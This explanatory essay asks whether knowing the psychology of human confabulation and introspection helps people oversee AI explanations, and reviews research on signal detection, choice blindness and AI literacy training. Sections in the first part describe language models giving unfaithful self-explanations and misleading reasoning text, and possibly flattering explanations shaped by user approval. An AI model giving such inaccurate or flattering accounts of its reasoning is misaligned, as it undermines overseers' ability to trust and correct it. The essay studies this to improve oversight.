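# Does understanding human psychology help people oversee AI systems?

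## The question and how to measure a good overseer

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, looks at what an AI system says or does and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. The European Union's AI Act and many guidelines elsewhere call for this kind of oversight in high-risk uses. Now that AI systems produce explanations along with their answers, the overseer has to judge both.

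A hospital pharmacist might ask an AI system whether a patient can safely add a second medicine to one they already take. The system says yes and explains fluently that the liver breaks the two drugs down by separate routes, so neither will build up. The pharmacist has to decide whether to believe the answer. The explanation poses a second problem, because it could be true of the drugs and still have played no part in producing the answer.

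People pose the same problem to each other, because their sincere accounts of why they did something are often wrong. Psychologists have studied these failures for half a century, which raises the question of whether an overseer who understands them would judge AI explanations better.

### Human explanations and AI explanations

Folk psychology is the set of everyday beliefs that people use to explain and predict what others think and do. One of these beliefs is that someone who gives a reason for an action, and isn't lying, has given the real reason. This assumes that people can learn their reasons through introspection, which means examining their own mental processes directly rather than observing their own behavior. When introspection fails, people may confabulate, which means they sincerely give a false account of their reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*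 (2026) describes confabulation in patients with certain brain lesions, who explain their behavior coherently and confidently. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that healthy people confabulate too.

Motivated reasoning, a different fault, is reasoning steered toward a conclusion that the reasoner wants or already holds. A pharmacist who distrusts a manufacturer may look harder for an objection to its product, and the objection may still be pharmacologically sound.

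Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce several kinds of text that look like an account of themselves. One kind is reasoning text, also called chain of thought, which a model writes step by step before its answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person's notes must be useful in the next ten seconds, but they need not record every calculation, and they may contain private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. So reasoning text can help produce an answer and still mislead anyone who reads it as a record of how the answer was produced. The paper also gives the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and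 14 to reach 42, but that list doesn't explain how it computed 42.

A post-hoc explanation is a model's account of an answer it has already given. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to match answers to their writers' ages. Researchers then revealed the correct matches and asked each model to explain its reasoning. The models attributed the error to the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The other explanations were not a sign of better judgment, however. The model that named the bias at work most fluently also showed the most of it in its answers.

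Self-report, the broadest of these terms, covers any statement a model makes about its own processes, states or reasons, such as "I did not take the patient's age into account". Many post-hoc explanations are also self-reports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about them. Developers train models to produce fluent, knowledgeable text, and nothing in that training requires models' statements about their own workings to be accurate. Models can also contradict their earlier explanations when someone rephrases the question.

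### Judging the answer and judging the explanation

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Much confusion about overseeing AI comes from failing to distinguish judging whether an answer is right from judging whether an explanation is faithful.

The pharmacist can check the answer against a table of drug interactions without knowing how the system reached it. The stated reason may help with this. If it is an argument about the liver, the pharmacist can check it against what is known about the liver, whatever went on inside the model. Faithfulness matters when the overseer can't check the answer, or wants to know how far to rely on the system with the next patient. A right answer can come with an unfaithful explanation, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer is especially useful to an overseer because it shows where the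 mistake lies.

People do not keep these judgments separate on their own. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read reasoning text, some of it with planted errors, and rated how much they agreed with the model and trusted it. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.82), and participants who gave higher ratings tended to catch fewer errors. Their trust seems to have depended more on the model's verdict than on the quality of its reasoning. The planted errors made the reasoning unsound, which is different from unfaithful, but people who miss a faulty step in the text are unlikely to notice when the text omits a cause of the model's answer.

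Faithfulness is also harder for researchers to establish than correctness, since there is no answer key for what caused an output. They can test it by asking a model how its input would have to change for its decision to change, making that edit, and running the model again. If the decision flips, the explanation was faithful in that respect. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used this kind of test and found that larger models did better, so it would be wrong to dismiss all AI explanations as unfaithful. But one style of prompting produced edits that were less faithful, even though they were smaller and closer to the evidence a human would cite. An overseer who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred these less faithful ones.

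### The steps in the argument

The idea that a knowledge of psychology helps overseers depends on six claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Psychologists have an accurate picture of how people explain themselves and where those explanations go wrong.
2. Other people can learn this picture from a course, a text or an expert.
3. Learning it changes how they judge explanations, and not only what they can repeat in a quiz.
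4. The change is a gain in sensitivity, meaning that they tell good testimony or answers from bad ones more often. A rise in skepticism, a lower willingness to accept anything, good or bad, would not be enough.
5. The gain carries over from human explanations to AI explanations.
6. AI explanations fail in ways similar enough to human ones for the lesson to help.

People who know both fields are likely to disagree about the sixth claim. In its favor, *Coherent Without Grounding* finds that a model explaining itself is structurally similar to a person confabulating, because the model produces probable text without access to the causes that text is supposed to describe. But confabulation is sincere by definition, and it isn't clear what sincerity would mean for a model. The pressures that shape explanations also differ between models and people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out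 that a model trained on users' approval may produce whatever explanation it predicts they will find satisfying, which is closer to flattery than to a gap in self-knowledge.

Whether psychology helps then depends largely on what the overseer has learned from it. The general lesson that a confident account of one's own reasons can be wrong probably applies to both people and models, but it doesn't help an overseer tell a good explanation from a bad one. Unless it also prompts the overseer to check explanations, it will probably just make them trust all explanations less. Detailed knowledge of which influences people overlook could lead an overseer to look for the wrong signs in a model.

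### Sensitivity and skepticism

To see whether that has happened, researchers need to measure sensitivity and skepticism separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Roughly, each AI answer gives the overseer an impression of how right it looks. Right answers look better on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The overseer sets a threshold and accepts any answer that looks better than that. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and skepticism is how high the overseer sets the threshold.

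The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 80% gives about 0.84 and 90% gives about 1.28. An overseer who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious they are.

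Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong, and three overseers go through them.

| Overseer | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 80% | 63 | 6 | 69 | 0.44 |
| More skeptical | 70% | 53% | 49 | 14 | 63 | 0.45 |
| More sensitive | 90% | 50% | 63 | 15 | 78 | 1.28 |

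The skeptical overseer has the same sensitivity as the starting overseer (the small difference is rounding) and has only raised the line for accepting an answer. It catches 8 more errors but rejects 14 more right answers. That trade is worthwhile only if letting an error through does more than 14/8, or 1.75, times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. This may well be true in a pharmacy, but probably isn't for a first draft of a routine letter. The sensitive overseer catches 9 more errors than the starting overseer without rejecting any more right answers.

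Counting only correct decisions would be a poor measure, because someone who accepted all 100 answers unread would decide correctly 70 times, more often than the overseer at the starting point. Counting only caught errors is worse, since the skeptical and sensitive overseers look almost identical, catching 14 and 15. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test of AI use rewards suspicion if it scores only caught errors.

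They also give the general formula for how strict to be. Leaving aside separate rewards for correct decisions, it comes to this:

β* = (share of right answers ÷ share of wrong answers) × (cost of rejecting a right answer ÷ cost of missing an error)

An overseer should reject an answer when their impression of it is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. With 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and both kinds of error equally bad, β* is about 2.3, so the overseer should want fairly strong grounds before rejecting anything. As missed errors become worse, β* falls and the overseer should reject more. The figures in the table imply that the overseer at the starting point draws the best line available to them if a missed error is about one and a half times as bad as a wrongful rejection, and that the skeptic does if it is about twice as bad. Either line can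 therefore be the right one, so skepticism can't count as better judgment until someone has decided how bad each kind of error is.

Some studies count a "hit" when a person follows correct advice, and others when a person catches an error, but d′ is the same under both definitions.

A starting d′ of 0.44 is close to what people achieve. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so these people were, if anything, too reluctant to take advice, and most of them would have done worse with more skepticism.

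In other settings, people show the opposite fault, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow automated advice and give too little weight to contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task. They corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already held favorable views of AI. A lesson that made everyone warier would help in a setting like that but do harm in many of those that Berger and colleagues studied, while greater sensitivity would help in both.

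The same measure works for explanations. The researcher compares how often the overseer believes faithful explanations with how often the overseer believes unfaithful ones. An overseer could score well on answers and near zero on explanations, so researchers should report the two scores separately.

### What comes closest to a direct test

Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment that teaches overseers about human confabulation and then measures how they judge AI explanations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that AI literacy courses should teach users that a model's explanations can be unfaithful, but it does not test such a course. The closest experiments teach people about AI, or tell them to be careful, and then measure how they use its advice.

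In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a short general introduction to ChatGPT (the control group) or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The students then solved eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. They also rejected 36.8% of the right ones, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Applying the formula to the group averages gives a d′ of about 0.73 for the control group and 0.37 for the students who had read the longer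 text. These figures are rough because there were so few students and only four puzzles of each kind, but they don't suggest that the longer text improved sensitivity.

Simply telling people to be skeptical did no better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments in which a total of 131 people sorted images using mock AI advice that got worse partway through. Participants told to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

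*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. It compared 76 pupils at a French middle school who had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail with 40 who had not. Two days after the workshop, all of them solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the defective prompts, against 66.7% in the control group, while the two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%). This pattern is what greater sensitivity would produce, but the test of whether the workshop affected the two kinds of prompt differently was not significant. The stronger evidence is that workshop pupils' judgments of the chatbot's responses matched the quality of the prompt more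 closely. After accepting a defective prompt, they also asked a follow-up question about twice as often as the control group.

The French pupils spent part of their two-hour workshop practicing: they predicted whether a prompt would work, read the output and revised the prompt. The Estonian students spent about four minutes with a text. That difference may be why the French lesson sharpened judgment while the Estonian one seems only to have lowered acceptance. The results may also differ because of who took part, since the French school assigned whole classes by timetable and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop were absent for the test.

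## How well people can explain their own choices

Teaching overseers about how people explain their own choices can help them only if what they learn is true, and psychologists have argued about the subject since 1977. Recent experiments show people explaining their choices much better than the best-known view predicts. That view, which some good evidence supports, is that people mostly work out their reasons after the fact, much as a stranger would.

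An overseer would want to know how often people are wrong about the reasons for their choices, and which influences they miss. It also matters whether people know anything about their own choices that an onlooker couldn't guess, and whether someone who gives a false reason believes it.

### The stockings and the pill

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that looked to shoppers like a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

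The same paper reports interviews from an earlier experiment, in which participants took electric shocks of rising intensity. The experimenters first gave some of them a fake pill and said it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which people usually feel when they get shocks. They expected these participants to blame the pill for their symptoms and so find the shocks easier to bear. These participants took four times as much current as those who had no pill to blame. Asked why, a typical participant said he used to build radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically found it interesting and thought it probably applied to many people, but not to them.

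People also give credit to things that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moved readers were, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact.

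Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a response by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, using theories picked up from their culture or from experience, rather than by consulting any record of what went on in their minds. People would therefore cite a stocking's weave as their reason for liking it, but not its place on the table, because only the weave seems a plausible cause. On this account, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked only that his worst enemies weren't there.

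If that is right, an outsider who shares the same theories should explain a person's choices as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of someone applying to be a crisis counselor. The researchers varied whether the file mentioned her good looks, her excellent academic record, a cup of coffee she had spilled at the interview or a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and said how much each of these five factors had influenced each rating. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how much such factors would influence their own ratings.

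For intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the women's reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' guesses were no better. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the prediction of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

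Nisbett and Wilson were more careful than many people who cite them. They say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They grant that shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. They also did not claim that people could never be accurate. Someone whom the researchers had warned in advance and interrupted in the middle of a decision might do better than someone questioned afterward.

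### Objections to the 1977 studies

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way no evidence could refute, and had defined causes so that participants could not have access to them. An experimenter finds a cause by comparing one group with another, but each participant sees only one version of the experiment. A difference between groups also doesn't show what influenced any particular participant.

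In one of the 1977 studies, students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this doubled the share of students who gave the target answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. But if 10% would have given the target answer without the word pairs, about half of those who gave it would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses it" may have been true for them. Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. The objection is weaker for the stockings study, because a ratio of nearly four to one means that position must have influenced many of the people who picked the rightmost pair, and none of them mentioned it.

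Smith and Miller also found that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the women did have access to their own mental processes. The original correlations compared averages across many women, and each used only five details, so they were a poor guide to what any individual knew. Smith and Miller advised studying when people have access to their mental processes instead of asking whether they do.

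Another complaint concerned demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment from which participants can guess what the researcher expects. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that the 1977 review of earlier research was selective and that its data did not hold up after accounting for such hints. Nisbett and Wilson had already acknowledged that hints might have contributed to results like the one with the Updike passage, where asking about the crib could easily suggest that it mattered.

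Philosophers have questioned whether the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, distinguishes the considerations a person acts on from whatever made those considerations persuasive. He imagines a Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit but whose moods affect what he sees in them. A reference to the singer Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian in one mood and might have struck him as imaginative in another. Moody's reason for a low grade is that the essay was pedestrian. His mood explains why he thought so, but it isn't a consideration he acted on. Similarly, a shopper may have chosen the right-hand stockings because they seemed smoother, which may have been an effect of their position. She would then be right about why she chose them, even though she was mistaken in thinking they were smoother.

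*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar argument about the stocking study. It argues that skeptics of introspection have made two mistakes. They expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision, when its proper object is the process of deciding. They also confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, a shopper's inability to say what caused her preference doesn't show that she observed her own deciding poorly.

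These distinctions are sound, and they limit what the stocking study can show about introspection, but they are less reassuring to someone who has to rely on the explanation. The shopper's explanation still isn't faithful, because if the researchers had rearranged the stockings, many shoppers would presumably have found the new right-hand pair smoother. Likewise, a dean who wants to know whether Moody will grade next week's essays by the same standard needs to know about Moody's moods, even if Moody accurately reports the considerations he acted on.

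### Explaining a choice one didn't make

A false explanation is hard to catch when nobody knows the true one. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) describe a way around this problem, called choice blindness, that they had introduced a year earlier. The experimenter shows a participant photographs of two women's faces, and the participant chooses the one they find more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter uses a card trick to switch the photographs, gives the participant the face they turned down, and asks why they chose it. Nothing the participant says in favor of this face can be the reason they chose it, because they chose the other one.

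In the 2005 experiment participants objected on the spot to only 13% of the switches. Even after adding those that participants said in later interviews they had noticed, the researchers counted no more than 26%. In most of the other cases people simply explained the choice. One said "I love blondes" after choosing the dark-haired woman. (In a related trick, people reject their own arguments when an experimenter presents them as someone else's.)

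The 2006 paper examined whether explanations of switched choices differed from explanations of real ones. Eighty people each saw 15 pairs of faces, chose one face from each pair, and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenters had switched. After removing the switches that participants noticed and a few unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of switched ones. Some explanations were short, averaging 20 words. The experimenter encouraged longer ones, lasting up to a minute, by nodding, smiling and asking follow-up questions.

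Johansson and colleagues expected huge differences between how people explained their real choices and how they explained switched ones. They thought people would hesitate more, give fewer details and show less warmth when explaining a face they had rejected. They counted hedging words, pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives, tenses and pronouns, and looked for wording that other researchers had linked to lying. They also used software that compares the meanings of texts by which words tend to occur together. Two of the more than 30 measures showed a difference, and only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of switched ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and neither remains statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of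 tests.

The failure to find differences counts as evidence because the method could detect differences in how people talk. The same word counts showed more than twenty significant differences between men's and women's explanations. In the 2005 experiment, people who rated the explanations without knowing which were which had also found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty.

This is a serious problem for anyone who judges explanations by their wording. Such a judge would probably have a d′ close to zero, meaning they could barely tell accurate explanations from mistaken ones, and becoming stricter wouldn't help. The reason given by the participant who loves blondes sounds ordinary, but someone with a record of which photograph they picked could spot the error at once.

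Moore and Haggard (2006) draw out a more unsettling reading in their *Commentary on 'How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know'*. If real and false explanations sound the same, perhaps people produce them in the same way, and the explanations of real choices are made up too. The data can't show whether this is true, because a person who remembers why they liked one face and a person who looks at another face and finds something to like in it may both talk about the eyes.

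Moore and Haggard also doubted that the result reveals much about ordinary life. Few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier, and inventing a reason may be easier than insisting that something has gone wrong. They added that some participants might suspect a switch but not want to tell the experimenter.

### Noticing the switch and saying nothing

Nearly twenty years later, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested that last suspicion with 64 people in two experiments. Participants chose between pictures 30 times on a computer. On eight of those choices, the program switched the chosen picture for another, showed it for five seconds and then asked for an explanation, while an eye tracker measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed the switches, gave participants a sheet with all the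 pairs and asked which ones had been switched.

| | Color photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 185 (56%) | 110 (60%) |
| Picked out afterward | 277 (84%) | 80 (43%) |
| Not reported at the time, but picked out afterward | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

(The last row leaves out a few explanations that hinted at a switch without clearly mentioning it.)

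Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the switches they let pass. With color photographs, people had noticed nearly all of these switches, but with faces, which are much closer to the original experiment, they could later pick out fewer than a third. Part of the difference is forgetting, because people later picked out only 53% of the face switches they had complained about aloud. If silently noticed switches are just as easy to forget, the figures suggest that people had noticed a little under half of the face switches they didn't report, after allowing for the 9% of unswitched pairs they picked by mistake. This rough estimate is consistent with people silently noticing some switches and missing others.

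The interviews explain why some people didn't object. With the color photographs, ten people never objected during the experiment, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight switches. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They knew the picture wasn't the one they had chosen, so strictly speaking they weren't confabulating.

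Some of what people said afterward may be hindsight. Before the researchers revealed the trick in the face experiment, 11 of 20 participants mentioned the switches. After the reveal, all 22 who answered the question claimed to have noticed. Grassi and colleagues suggest that the others may have noticed but thought it not worth mentioning. But people who have just learned about a trick may also prefer to believe they saw through it.

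Pupil size doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit. In both experiments, pupils were wider after switches than after ordinary trials, including switches that participants didn't report at the time. The most informative cases are switches that people neither reported nor picked out later. The photograph experiment had usable recordings of only 16 such trials, from 11 people, and the widening in those could have been due to chance. In the face experiment, the widening was statistically reliable in these cases too. People may have noticed the switch and forgotten it, or their pupils may have responded to a mismatch they never became aware of. An earlier eye-tracking study had favored the second kind of explanation.

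These results shouldn't simply replace the older ones. Participants reported more than half of the switches on a computer but only 13% in the original card version. On a computer, they can blame a switch on a computer error, but a person holding a photograph they think they just chose has to doubt either their memory or the experimenter. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks, though they see no reason why people should notice switches without mentioning them only at a computer.

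The warning about wording holds even if some people in the 2006 study noticed the switch and kept quiet. Some of the false explanations would then have been deliberate inventions, and nobody could tell those from the real ones either.

### Choosing a home and knowing why

The stocking and face experiments both rely on a trick. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked how well people understand choices that nobody has tampered with. They ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In the first two, each participant made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted in their choices.

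To check these reports the researchers needed to know what had really counted. The simplest of their models assumes that a person gives each home a score and tends to pick the higher one:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ is how good the home is on the first attribute and w₁ is the weight the person gives to it. Someone who cares only about size has a large weight for size and zero for everything else. From 100 of one person's choices, a computer can estimate the weights that best fit those choices. The researchers also fitted versions in which people took shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Only 40% of the participants used the full formula, which earlier studies had assumed everyone used.

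The reported weights were close to the fitted ones. For each participant the researchers calculated the correlation between the two across the nine attributes, and the average was 0.80 in the first study and 0.86 in the second. In a third study people chose between real movies, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. There the average was 0.57. (Researchers have since asked language models to report their attribute weights too.)

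About half of the people choosing homes went by a single attribute, so they only had to remember which one. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for movies. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

The last two studies applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Each of 421 observers saw all the choices that one earlier participant had made and tried to work out the weights behind them. Unlike the choosers, the observers were offered a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. The observers did worse even though they had far more information than those in 1977, who saw only a summary. So the choosers weren't relying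 only on common beliefs about what people want in a home, or on what they could infer from their own choices.

Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation for the choosers' advantage, but they don't claim to have proved it. Choosers might instead be drawing on what they already knew about themselves, such as that they have always hated small homes. Two findings count against this alternative: people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate about their choices, and observers similar in age or background to the chooser did no better than other observers. For an overseer, the source of the advantage may not matter much, since the chooser is worth asking either way.

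The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict how well people would do. Their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. The experts correctly predicted how many people would describe their method accurately, but an overseer who learned about self-knowledge from a typical member of this group would underestimate how much people know about the weights behind their choices.

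### When to believe a person's account

Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would explain themselves accurately when the real influence was noticeable and was the kind of thing they expected to matter. The results on homes fit that prediction, since people expect size and traffic to matter and the table made both easy to see. But the results count against the further claim that an observer would do just as well.

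People are worst at reporting influences they would never think to list. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants kept denying it. Morris and colleagues accept that their task may have made self-knowledge easier than usual. Real homes don't come with a table of attributes, and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They propose adding a subtle visual cue of a kind that shifts people's choices, to test whether participants can report an unexpected influence in a task where they otherwise know themselves well.

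People also seem more likely to notice a switch when they care about the choice or are sure of it. In both experiments by Grassi and colleagues, participants were more likely to report a switch when they had been confident in their choice, and less likely when the two faces were about equally attractive. A chance to win a gift voucher made no difference, but Grassi and colleagues cite other studies where the choices mattered more to participants. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the switches, and people answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught nearly all of them.

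How well people explain a choice probably also depends on when they are asked and what they are asked. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was in front of them and substitute the usual causes of such a choice. Moore and Haggard argue that people generally know what they did and that they meant to do it, but that their reasons are more open to later revision. If so, a pharmacist's answer to "Did you check the dose?" deserves more trust than the answer to "Why did you approve it?", especially a month later.

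People are therefore often right about the things they were weighing up but often unaware of what else affected them. The claim that people always confabulate is itself inaccurate folk psychology. An overseer who believed it would dismiss the home-hunters' mostly accurate reports along with the shoppers' claims about the stockings, and so would doubt more explanations without getting better at telling which ones were accurate.

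Even so, an overseer can't tell from these findings which individuals to believe. People's accuracy in the studies of homes and movies ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured reasoning ability, attention and many other traits, but neither these nor people's ratings of their own insight into themselves reliably predicted who would be accurate.

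## Why people think they understand human decisions better than algorithms

Few people have read the experiments on stockings or rental homes, so anyone who teaches overseers how people explain their own decisions has to start from what the overseers already believe. Untrained people tend to think they know how other people make decisions but not how algorithms do, and their understanding of other people is largely an illusion. Learning some psychology could correct that illusion, but this may make people more willing to accept AI without making them more careful with it.

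A Wisconsin court case shows how these beliefs affect which decisions people want explained. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. He got six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him as likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that nobody could tell how the algorithm had arrived at the rating because it was a trade secret. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, point out that judges also assess defendants without explaining how, and that this seems to worry people less.

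The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describe three surveys of about 200 people each. Participants read about a decision by either a person or an algorithm and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the decider should have to explain it. Ratings were higher for the algorithm each time, by 0.62 points for a prison sentence, 0.93 for a job application and 0.34 for a medical scan.

### Asking people to explain a decision

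Psychologists can expose this kind of overconfidence by asking people to explain how something works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday things such as zippers, and that they lower their estimates after trying to explain them. This overestimation is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

Bonezzi and colleagues applied the method to decisions in three experiments with 1,199 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about either a person or an algorithm assessing a prisoner up for parole, screening a job applicant's video interview or examining an MRI scan. Half rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7. The other half first explained the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they got stuck, and then gave their rating. Each figure below is the average for a separate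 group of about 100 people.

| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, no explanation first | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| MRI scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain how decisions are made lowered people's ratings of their own understanding by 1.0 to 1.4 standard deviations for human decision-makers, but by only 0.3 to 0.6 for algorithms. People who had tried to explain how a judge assesses a prisoner said they understood the judge hardly better than the algorithm. Those who had tried to explain a recruiter's decisions still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm.

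A lower rating doesn't prove that someone has discovered a particular gap in their knowledge. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that people who had tried to explain one device, such as a zipper, also claimed to know less about devices they hadn't explained, such as helicopters. Ratings fell a little even among people who had only copied out a description of a bedroom before rating the devices again. The figures in the table can't be explained by rating twice, because each participant there gave only one rating. But some of the drop may be general modesty, and the ratings for humans could also fall further because they started higher.

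The better evidence for an illusion comes from testing what people know. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, studied robots that prepare drugs for infusion, a job that pharmacists otherwise do. In one experiment, 130 people rated their understanding of either the pharmacists or the robots and then answered three multiple-choice questions about the procedure. The pharmacist group rated their understanding higher than the robot group did (5.24 against 4.41 out of 7). But the pharmacist group averaged 1.14 correct answers and the robot group 0.95, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each question had three options, so guessing every time would give an average of 1 correct answer.

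### Projecting one's own thinking

Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion is stronger for human decisions partly because of projection. People imagine how they would make a decision and assume someone else makes it in much the same way. They do this less with an algorithm because it seems less like them.

To test this, the researchers told some of 400 participants that assessing the risk of reoffending is rather easy and that ordinary people are good at it. They told the others that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. Participants then rated how well they understood how they themselves would assess the risk and how a judge or an algorithm does. The "easy" group rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64 on average, compared with 3.76 in the "difficult" group, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The message made almost no difference to the ratings for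 the algorithm (3.96 and 3.99). The illusion was also larger in the "easy" group, who lowered their rating for the judge by 1.38 points after trying to explain the judge's process, compared with 0.48 in the "difficult" group.

People's ratings of their own understanding correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with their ratings for the algorithm (0.48). The correlation for the algorithm is still substantial, so people may project onto algorithms too, or some may give high ratings to everything.

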